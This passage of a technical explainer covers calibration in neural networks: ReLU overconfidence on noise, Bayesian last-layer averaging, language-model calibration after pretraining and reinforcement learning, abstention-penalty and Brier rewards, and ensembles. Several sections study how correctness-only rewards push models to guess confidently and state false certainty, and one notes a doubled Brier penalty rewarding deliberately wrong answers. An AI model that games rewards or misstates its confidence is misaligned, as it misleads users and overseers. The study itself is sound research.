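The networks were less confident on noise than on real images, but their confidence was still far above chance, which is 10% for the first three datasets and 1% for CIFAR-100. The scaling factors were modest. When Hein and colleagues projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, over 98% of the noise images for every dataset still got confidence above 95%.

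One remedy is to train the network on noise images as well, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. For each noise image, training searches for a nearby version that gives the network the highest confidence, and uses that version. This reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise to 10% without hurting its accuracy. But its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes it had never seen, stayed at 76%, and scaling up images of random pixels by a factor of 45 was still enough to push its confidence on them to 99.9%.

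### A Gaussian over the last layer

All of these networks use a single setting of θ. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) analyzed the effect of averaging over many settings instead, even when only the last layer's weights vary.

With two classes, the network needs only one logit s, and the probability of the first class is σ(s). The hidden layers turn the input x into a vector of features φ, and the last layer computes s = w·φ. Suppose w follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights μ, with covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of the components of w is Gaussian, so s is Gaussian with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The model average is the mean of σ(s) over this distribution.

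That mean has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below t. The curve Φ(√(π/8)·s) has the same slope as σ(s) at zero and stays close to it elsewhere. Its average over s is the probability that Z − √(π/8)·s is negative. This difference is a normal variable with mean −√(π/8)·m and variance 1 + πv/8, so the probability is Φ(√(π/8)·m / √(1 + πv/8)). Changing Φ back into σ gives

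average probability ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

This is the probit approximation, which MacKay had already used in 1992.

In the outermost region, the features grow in proportion to the distance d from the data, so the mean logit m grows like d and the variance v like d². If m = d and v = d², the single network outputs σ(10), or 0.99995, at d = 10. For the average, the denominator is √(1 + 39.3), or about 6.3, and the probability is σ(1.58), or about 0.83. (The exact average is about 0.84.) The denominator acts like a temperature that depends on the input, whereas temperature scaling uses the same number everywhere. It is close to 1 where v is small and reaches about 63 at d = 100.

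However, the average confidence levels off at 0.83 as d increases, rather than falling to 0.5, because the ratio m/√(1 + πv/8) approaches √(8/π), or about 1.6. Far from the data, almost every sampled w gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of samples that predict the first class. When the mean and standard deviation of the logit are equal, that share is 84% at any distance.

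The general result for the last layer is that, as the distance grows, the confidence approaches a limit no greater than

σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction in weight space. This bound is always below 1, but it can be too weak to matter. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and λ is 1, the bound is 0.96. If λ is 0.01, it differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴. The "fixes" in the paper's title therefore claims more than the theorem delivers, though Gillis and Trappenberg use the same word for the method in their 2026 survey.

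Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes, where chance is 50%. They compared average confidence on familiar images with average confidence on noise images multiplied by 100.

| Classes from | Familiar, single network | Familiar, averaged | Noise, single network | Noise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
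| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Averaging removed most of the confidence on distant noise, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images by 19 to 28 percentage points. Under the probit approximation, averaging can't change which class the model predicts, because the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when m is positive. It therefore lowers confidence without changing accuracy, and the averaged models were probably underconfident on familiar images.

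The size of the drop in confidence depends on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a wider prior lowers confidence on every input, including familiar ones. They tuned the width for both low negative log-likelihood on held-out images and high uncertainty on noise, so their result on noise is partly due to the tuning.

The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer average had a confidence of 17% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 6% for CIFAR-100, but 99.9% for MNIST. A Gaussian over the weights of all layers lowered confidence to 56% for MNIST but raised it to 62% for CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data, which is hard to reconcile with the last-layer result for MNIST.

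With a last-layer Gaussian, confidence also depends on the input only through the features that reach the last layer. If the hidden layers map an unfamiliar photograph to the same features as a typical cat photograph, then m and v are the same for both, and so is the confidence.

### Making the variance grow faster

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of hidden units. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch on or off, so the mean logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance d. If new units kept switching on as d increased, the standard deviation would grow faster than the mean.

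Suppose that, along a line, there is a ReLU unit that switches on at every distance c from the origin, each with its own independent random weight centred on zero. At distance d, the unit at c outputs d − c if c is less than d, and zero otherwise. The total variance is then proportional to

∫₀^d (d − c)² dc = d³/3

In the limit of infinitely many units, their sum is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula gives its variance at any input, so the units do not have to be stored. The extension adds this variance to that of each logit. The mean logits stay the same, and the added variance is negligible near the origin, where the training data can be placed by centring and rescaling them. The extension therefore works on a Bayesian network that is already trained.

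The mean grows like d and the standard deviation like d^(3/2), so their ratio shrinks towards zero. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence then falls to 1/K for any number of classes K, if one uses the probit approximation and treats the network as linear in its weights. The table continues the earlier example, with an added variance of d³/100.

| Distance d | Single network | v = d² | v = d² + d³/100 |
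|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.756 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.618 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

Confidence falls slowly in this example, but the rate depends on the size of the added variance. In experiments on four image datasets, confidence fell to chance level after only modest scaling of the test images.

Most unfamiliar photographs are not far from the training images in this sense, so the variance added at the input would barely affect them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore applied the same construction to the features in each hidden layer. They then tested whether confidence could separate unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar, using a threshold that accepted 95% of the latter. On average over five sets of unfamiliar images, 38.9% passed the threshold with a single network,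 29.8% with a last-layer Gaussian and 24.2% with the extension.

That last figure comes from tuning the added variance partly on noise images, which slightly worsened the ECE on familiar data. Tuning on ImageNet photographs instead of noise further improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but worsened the ECE more. Each layer has only one setting for the added variance, so the variance can't be large for unfamiliar images and small for nearby familiar ones.

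The cubic growth is also a choice of prior. Any variance that grows faster than d² would bring confidence down to chance in the limit, and the training data don't determine the rate. The guarantee helps avoid extreme confidence, but it doesn't mean the network has learned how uncertain to be at a particular distance.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern that seems to contradict the ReLU theorem. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant, which was often close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier trained with the NLL, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set, so with ten equally common classes the confidence would fall towards 10%.

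They tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs and skin images from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily this model told them apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. The evidence for text is weaker because it comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews, for which they kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network got wrong. Networks are often less confident on their errors even without a shift.

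Kang and colleagues propose that, after training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs mostly lie along these directions. Features of unfamiliar inputs align with them less well, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of its input. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant prediction. In networks that predict a number along with a variance, the predicted variance rose as inputs became less like the training data, so not all outputs simply get smaller.

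Both results can be true because Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits the length of the input vector, while the ReLU theorem lets it grow without bound. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. If an unfamiliar image produces a logit margin of 0.1 between two classes, the confidence is 0.52. Multiplying that image by 100 raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The ReLU theorem is therefore most relevant to inputs with no fixed range, such as amounts of money or faulty sensor readings, while reversion to a constant is more relevant to images with valid pixel values.

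The ReLU theorem applies to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but not to standard transformers, because their layer normalization rescales each input's features to a common size. Kang and colleagues observed the same shrinking features in small image networks with layer normalization, so reversion can also occur in networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

A network's confidence can fall towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs and still be far too high. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise than on CIFAR-10 photographs, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but its confidence on noise was still 82.5%, far above the 10% of a uniform guess over ten classes. Its confidence on photographs of classrooms was lower, averaging 74%, so confidence doesn't always fall further for inputs that look stranger to a person.

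Reversion to a constant output can still be useful if that output is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant choice is to decline. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar, and received higher rewards than ordinary classifiers that always named a class. The comparison favours the reward networks, though, because one could also have let the classifiers decline when their confidence was low.

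Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, and say they cannot yet predict when reversion will occur. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary digits in an MNIST network and moved its predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the image moved predictions toward the constant, as expected, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised the predicted age. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

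The cat on grass may be another such case. Its pixel values are ordinary, so the ReLU theorem doesn't apply to it. If the network has learned to classify by background, the grass produces strong, familiar features, so we shouldn't expect them to shrink. The network can be confident and wrong about a photograph that is unusual only in how it combines familiar parts.

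## Why do language models lose calibration after pretraining?

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text with the NLL, the same loss that image classifiers use. They then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with an objective that isn't a proper scoring rule. Pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, but post-trained models tend to be overconfident.

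### Calibration from next-token training

Suppose 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". Because the NLL is a strictly proper score, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that minimizing the NLL is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the data and the model, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

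Image classifiers trained with the same loss become overconfident partly because they train on the same examples many times and can fit them perfectly. Pretraining usually covers most of its text only once or a few times, and no model predicts every token correctly. Doubling all the logits would raise the loss on the many tokens the model gets wrong, so the logits stop growing at a finite size. Since most of the text is new to the model during training, this size is also about right for test text, and temperature scaling would find a best temperature close to 1.

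The resulting probabilities match the training text, which may be wrong. If 30% of the web pages that discuss a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts those pages perfectly gives that answer a probability of 0.3. Calibration on exam questions therefore depends on the training text containing enough similar questions with mostly correct answers.

A calibrated model can also produce many false statements. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a probability of 1/365 for each day is calibrated, but a date drawn from this distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and shows that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the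 model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A reader who sees only the date can't tell from the model's low probability that it is a guess.

### Three ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. This works well when the answer is a single letter from A to D. With free-form answers, different phrasings of the same answer split the probability. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.5 and "It is Canberra" 0.3, its confidence that the answer is Canberra is at least 0.8, so either probability alone understates it.

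Repeated sampling avoids this problem. It involves asking a model the same question, say, ten times and counting how many of the answers agree in meaning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The disagreement between the dates shows that the model was guessing, even though each date looks like a confident answer on its own.

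One can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This works for almost any task and doesn't require access to the token probabilities, but pretraining gives little reason to expect the stated confidence to be calibrated. Pretraining makes the model likely to write "I'm 90% sure" where people tend to write it, whether or not the model's own answer has a 90% chance of being right. A hybrid method is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to the token "true".

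*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model can be well calibrated in one of these kinds of confidence and badly calibrated in another. The gap can be large for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.36 for the token probabilities of the final answer in a model that was right 63% of the time. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer tokens get probabilities close to 1, even though sampling the reasoning again could give a different answer.

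### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that pretrained models could evaluate their own answers through the probability they gave to "true". Xie and colleagues note that these self-evaluations became significantly better calibrated with more worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that calibration worsened after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer.

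Developers have published little about calibration since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public weights.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It tests the tuned versions with and without the chat format, which marks the text as messages between a user and an assistant. The table gives the average ECE of the six models on MMLU questions.

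| Source of confidence | Pretrained | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

For the answer letters, tuning raised the ECE of all six models, although it also raised their accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE occurred without the chat format. The stated confidences were badly calibrated even before tuning, as one would expect if pretraining calibrates only the token probabilities. The values in the lower rows are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. A model that always stated 90% would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test.

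The same researchers also found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed each option either in the assistant's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's reply, by 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale. The gaps were smaller for GPT-5.2, at 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence across them should sum to at most 100%. Depending on the method, the average sum was 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and 135% to 243% for the user's.

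Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself, since it would usually choose the one with the highest probability. In this experiment, the researchers wrote the replies and most of them were wrong, so the results may overstate the effect in ordinary use. The two versions of the percentage question also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Still, moving the answer into the user's message is an easy correction, and it lowered the average ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three methods.

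### Rewarding only correct answers

Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so comparing models before and after it doesn't show which kind harms calibration. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is easier to analyze. The model writes a response, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

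Suppose a model faces many questions of a kind where its best answer is right 70% of the time and its second-best answer is right the other 30%. If it gives the best answer with probability π, its expected reward is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

This is highest at π = 1, where the expected reward is 0.7. At the calibrated choice, π = 0.7, the expected reward is only 0.58. Training therefore pushes π towards 1, and confidence measured from token probabilities or repeated sampling rises with it, while the accuracy of the best answer stays at 0.7. Minimising the NLL would not have this effect, because assigning zero probability to an answer that is right 30% of the time would make the expected loss infinite.

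*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related but stronger argument that, without a term that rewards variety, the optimum puts all the probability on a single response. That doesn't follow if a question has several correct responses, because any split of probability among them earns the full reward. Maximizing the reward removes only the uncertainty between answers with different chances of being right.

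Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems raised its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on AIME24, a set of competition problems. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Across five maths benchmarks, average overconfidence in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

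The overall ECE for token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The paper's confidence and ECE figures are also hard to reconcile. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. After training, accuracy on AIME24 was 42.5%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. It must have used different confidence scores for the two results. The rise in confidence agrees with the theory, but the evidence that overall calibration got worse is weak.

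Xie and colleagues compared three training objectives on the same data. They started with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through GRPO, and trained a separate copy with each objective. One copy was trained on correct examples with the NLL (supervised tuning), one with GRPO, and one with DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The table shows averages over seven tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

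| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although the paper's abstract claims that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The experiment shows that supervised tuning can restore calibration after reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the supervised copy learned to predict correctness with a proper score. We can't assume that ordinary instruction tuning on other material would do the same.

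Better calibration also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look things up. Xie and colleagues built a system that answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only when its confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the model's confidences were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised copy, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

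### Guessing and "I don't know"

A model could also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60, while the second guesses and scores 70 on average, despite giving about 30 false answers. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses, and training on the same 0-or-1 reward directly favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since adding a few tests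 for hallucination would do little to offset the many that reward guessing. Their account of the incentive is convincing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in deployed models it explains.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a scheme from Kalai and colleagues' work with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

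p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, the second model's average score falls from 70 to 40, while the first model still scores 60.

With a single threshold t, a model doesn't need to estimate its exact chance p of being right. If t = 0.75, a model that can only classify p as above or below 0.75 does as well as one that estimates p precisely.

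### Rewarding accurate confidence

To reward the full range of probabilities, one can make the model state a confidence q along with its answer and score both. Damani and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

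p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while a stated confidence of 1 gives 0.40.

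This reward can be derived from the abstention penalty. Suppose the model is scored at every threshold t, with weight 2(1 − t), and it answers where t is below q and abstains elsewhere. The total score for a correct answer is the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)². For a wrong answer it is minus the integral of 2t over the same range, or −q². These are the two rewards above. Tan and colleagues prove that other non-negative weights also give rewards under which giving the best available answer and reporting honest confidence is optimal.

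If the Brier term is given double weight, the expected reward for an honest confidence is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.08 for its best attempt, but it can get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty creates the same problem when p is below about 0.65.

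Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives its accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the modified version leaves out some of those paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
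| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, a set of maths problems, it fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while the single Brier penalty lowered it by only one or two percentage points. On another maths dataset the double penalty barely affected accuracy, so a badly designed reward doesn't always cause accuracy to collapse.

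Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the single Brier penalty on their own version of HotpotQA, then tested it on that dataset and six others. They compared this model with a second copy trained only for correctness, both alone and paired with a separate network that predicted whether its answers were right.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
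|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone must have stated a confidence close to 100% on almost every question, because its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, training for correctness raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 with almost no gain in accuracy. This is clearer evidence of harm than the HotpotQA results, where higher accuracy lowered the ECE.

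The Brier reward nearly eliminated the miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, the ECE on maths fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10. A variant first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy outside maths dropped significantly.

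Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward. Accuracy on AIME24 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained for correctness and asked to state its confidence. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so that gap could be partly chance, but accuracy on a set of programming problems also fell, from 32.0% to 26.7%. The derivation above shows only that giving the most accurate answer with an honest confidence is optimal, not that training will reach this optimum, so these results don't contradict it.

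Ma and colleagues suggest that the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other during training. If a model gives higher confidence to responses that are more often right, making those responses more likely also raises its average confidence, which should fall if the model is overconfident. They instead apply the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence combines the correctness of the particular response with the share of sampled responses to the same question that were correct. Across five maths benchmarks, this method reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward.

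All of these methods change what training rewards, whereas Bayesian methods and ensembles change how many parameter settings contribute to a prediction. In logistic regression, some of the overconfidence comes from treating uncertain weights as exact, and averaging over weights addresses that cause. With a reward for correctness alone, however, even a model that assigned its best answer the correct probability, say 70%, would get the highest expected reward by always giving that answer. If five models trained separately for this reward all settle on the same answer with confidence near 1, their average confidence is also near 1 and their disagreement is near zero. Averaging lowers confidence only where the models settle on different answers.

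## How does averaging over many networks change confidence?

Averaging the probabilities of several networks gives a prediction that is at most as confident as the members are on average. This holds however the networks were trained. The loss of confidence helps when the members are overconfident, but the average of calibrated members is generally underconfident.

### Why an average can't be more confident than its members

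For an input x, let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over M members. Call the class with the highest average A. Each member's confidence is its largest probability, so p_m(A) can't exceed it. Averaging over the members gives

max_k p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(A) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k)

If the class that the averaged prediction ranks highest, A, is also the top class (or tied for it) for every member, the average's confidence equals the members' mean confidence. If some members choose a different class, the average is less confident than that. For example, if five members all choose A with confidences from 0.6 to 0.99, the average's confidence is the mean of those five values.

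Suppose five networks each classify an input as A or B with a confidence of 0.98. If four choose A and one chooses B, the average probability of A is (4 × 0.98 + 0.02)/5, or about 0.79.

A similar inequality holds for the NLL. Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. Minus the logarithm is convex, so if y is the correct class,

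−log p̄(y) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m −log p_m(y)

In the example, the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.24 if A is correct and 1.55 if B is, while the members' mean NLL is 0.80 and 3.13 respectively. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged prediction's NLL is no higher than the members' mean, but individual members can still do better. If A is correct, four of the five do, each with an NLL of only 0.02.

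Averaging the members' probabilities improves the Brier score, relative to the members' average score, by exactly the variance of those probabilities, summed over the classes if there are more than two. McAfee and Barnes (2025) derive this briefly in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*. The variance doesn't depend on the correct answer, so one can compute the improvement without labels. But both results are about proper scores, which reward accuracy as well as calibration, so neither implies that the average is better calibrated.

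### How averaging can correct overconfidence

Suppose the five networks classify 1,000 inputs, always with a confidence of 0.98. On 800 inputs they agree and are right 98% of the time. On the other 200 they split four to one, and the majority is right 79% of the time. Their averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.98 on the first group and 0.79 on the second, so it is calibrated on both.

Each member is overconfident. If the members dissent equally often, each is right on about 67% of the inputs where they disagree and 92% of all inputs, but its confidence is always 0.98. Averaging corrects this without labels, because the members disagree on the inputs where they are less reliable. Temperature scaling could also lower a member's confidence from 0.98 to 0.92, but it would make the same change on all 1,000 inputs.

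Averaging doesn't guarantee that the majority is right 79% of the time, however. If the majority were right on 95% of the split inputs, the average would be underconfident on them, and if it were right on 60%, the average would still be overconfident. Averaging also can't correct errors that all the members share. If all five networks have learned to classify animals by the background, they make the same mistake on the cat on grass, and the average is as confident as they are.

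### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Suppose two forecasters predict whether it will rain, and the prior probability of rain is 0.5. Each has a separate piece of evidence that indicates the correct outcome 70% of the time, and the two pieces are independent given the outcome. Each forecaster therefore gives rain a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 and is perfectly calibrated.

When both forecasters give rain a probability of 0.7, each one's evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 7/3. The combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. The average is still 0.7, because averaging doesn't add the second forecaster's new evidence to the first's.

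The forecasters agree on 58% of days. On those days, their average has a confidence of 0.7 but is right 84% of the time. On the other days, the average is 0.5, which is calibrated. The average's ECE is therefore 0.58 × 0.145, about 0.084, compared with zero for each forecaster. Its Brier score is 0.193, better than each forecaster's 0.21. The average is more informative than either forecast but worse calibrated. Applying a temperature of 0.5 doubles its log odds and makes it perfectly calibrated.

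Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* that any positively weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event is uncalibrated.

One can prove this with a score that Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, call the deviation from calibration. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the score is

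DC(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the actual Brier score, and the second is the Brier score one would expect if the forecasts were right. For a calibrated forecast the two are equal and DC is zero. A negative value indicates underconfidence. Since y² = y, the score can also be written as E[y − 2yp − p + 2p²]. Averaging the members affects only the squared term, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares by the variance. Hence

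DC(p̄) = mean of DC(p_m) − 2V

where V is the variance of the members' forecasts on the same input, averaged over inputs. If every member is calibrated and they sometimes differ, DC(p̄) is negative, so the average can't be calibrated. For the two rain forecasters, V is 0.0168 and DC(p̄) is −0.034.

Rahaman and Thiery define a calibrated forecast as one that gives the true probability for every input. Any two such forecasts would be identical, which would make their result vacuous, but their proof requires only the ordinary definition of calibration.

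The error the theorem implies can be small. For example, if calibrated members typically differ from their average by 0.05, V is 0.0025 and DC falls by only 0.005.

Networks trained on the same data are also less independent than the two forecasters. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that such networks are independent only given the dataset, because they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Both networks are trained on the same evidence, so multiplying their odds would count it twice. If two networks learned the same function, averaging them would not change their calibration.

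In practice, each network's output also contains some random error from its own training run. Averaging removes part of this error, which makes the prediction more accurate, much as new evidence would, but confidence stays the same or falls. Real ensembles are therefore between identical networks and independent forecasters.

### Accuracy gains and underconfidence

The gain in accuracy sets a minimum for the underconfidence. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, consider members whose average confidence equals their accuracy over the whole dataset. If the ensemble has this property too, then

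ensemble accuracy = ensemble confidence ≤ mean member confidence = mean member accuracy

where all the confidences are averages over the dataset. A calibrated average of calibrated members therefore can't be more accurate than those members are on average. Conversely, if averaging calibrated members raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 5 points on average, and its ECE must be at least 0.05.

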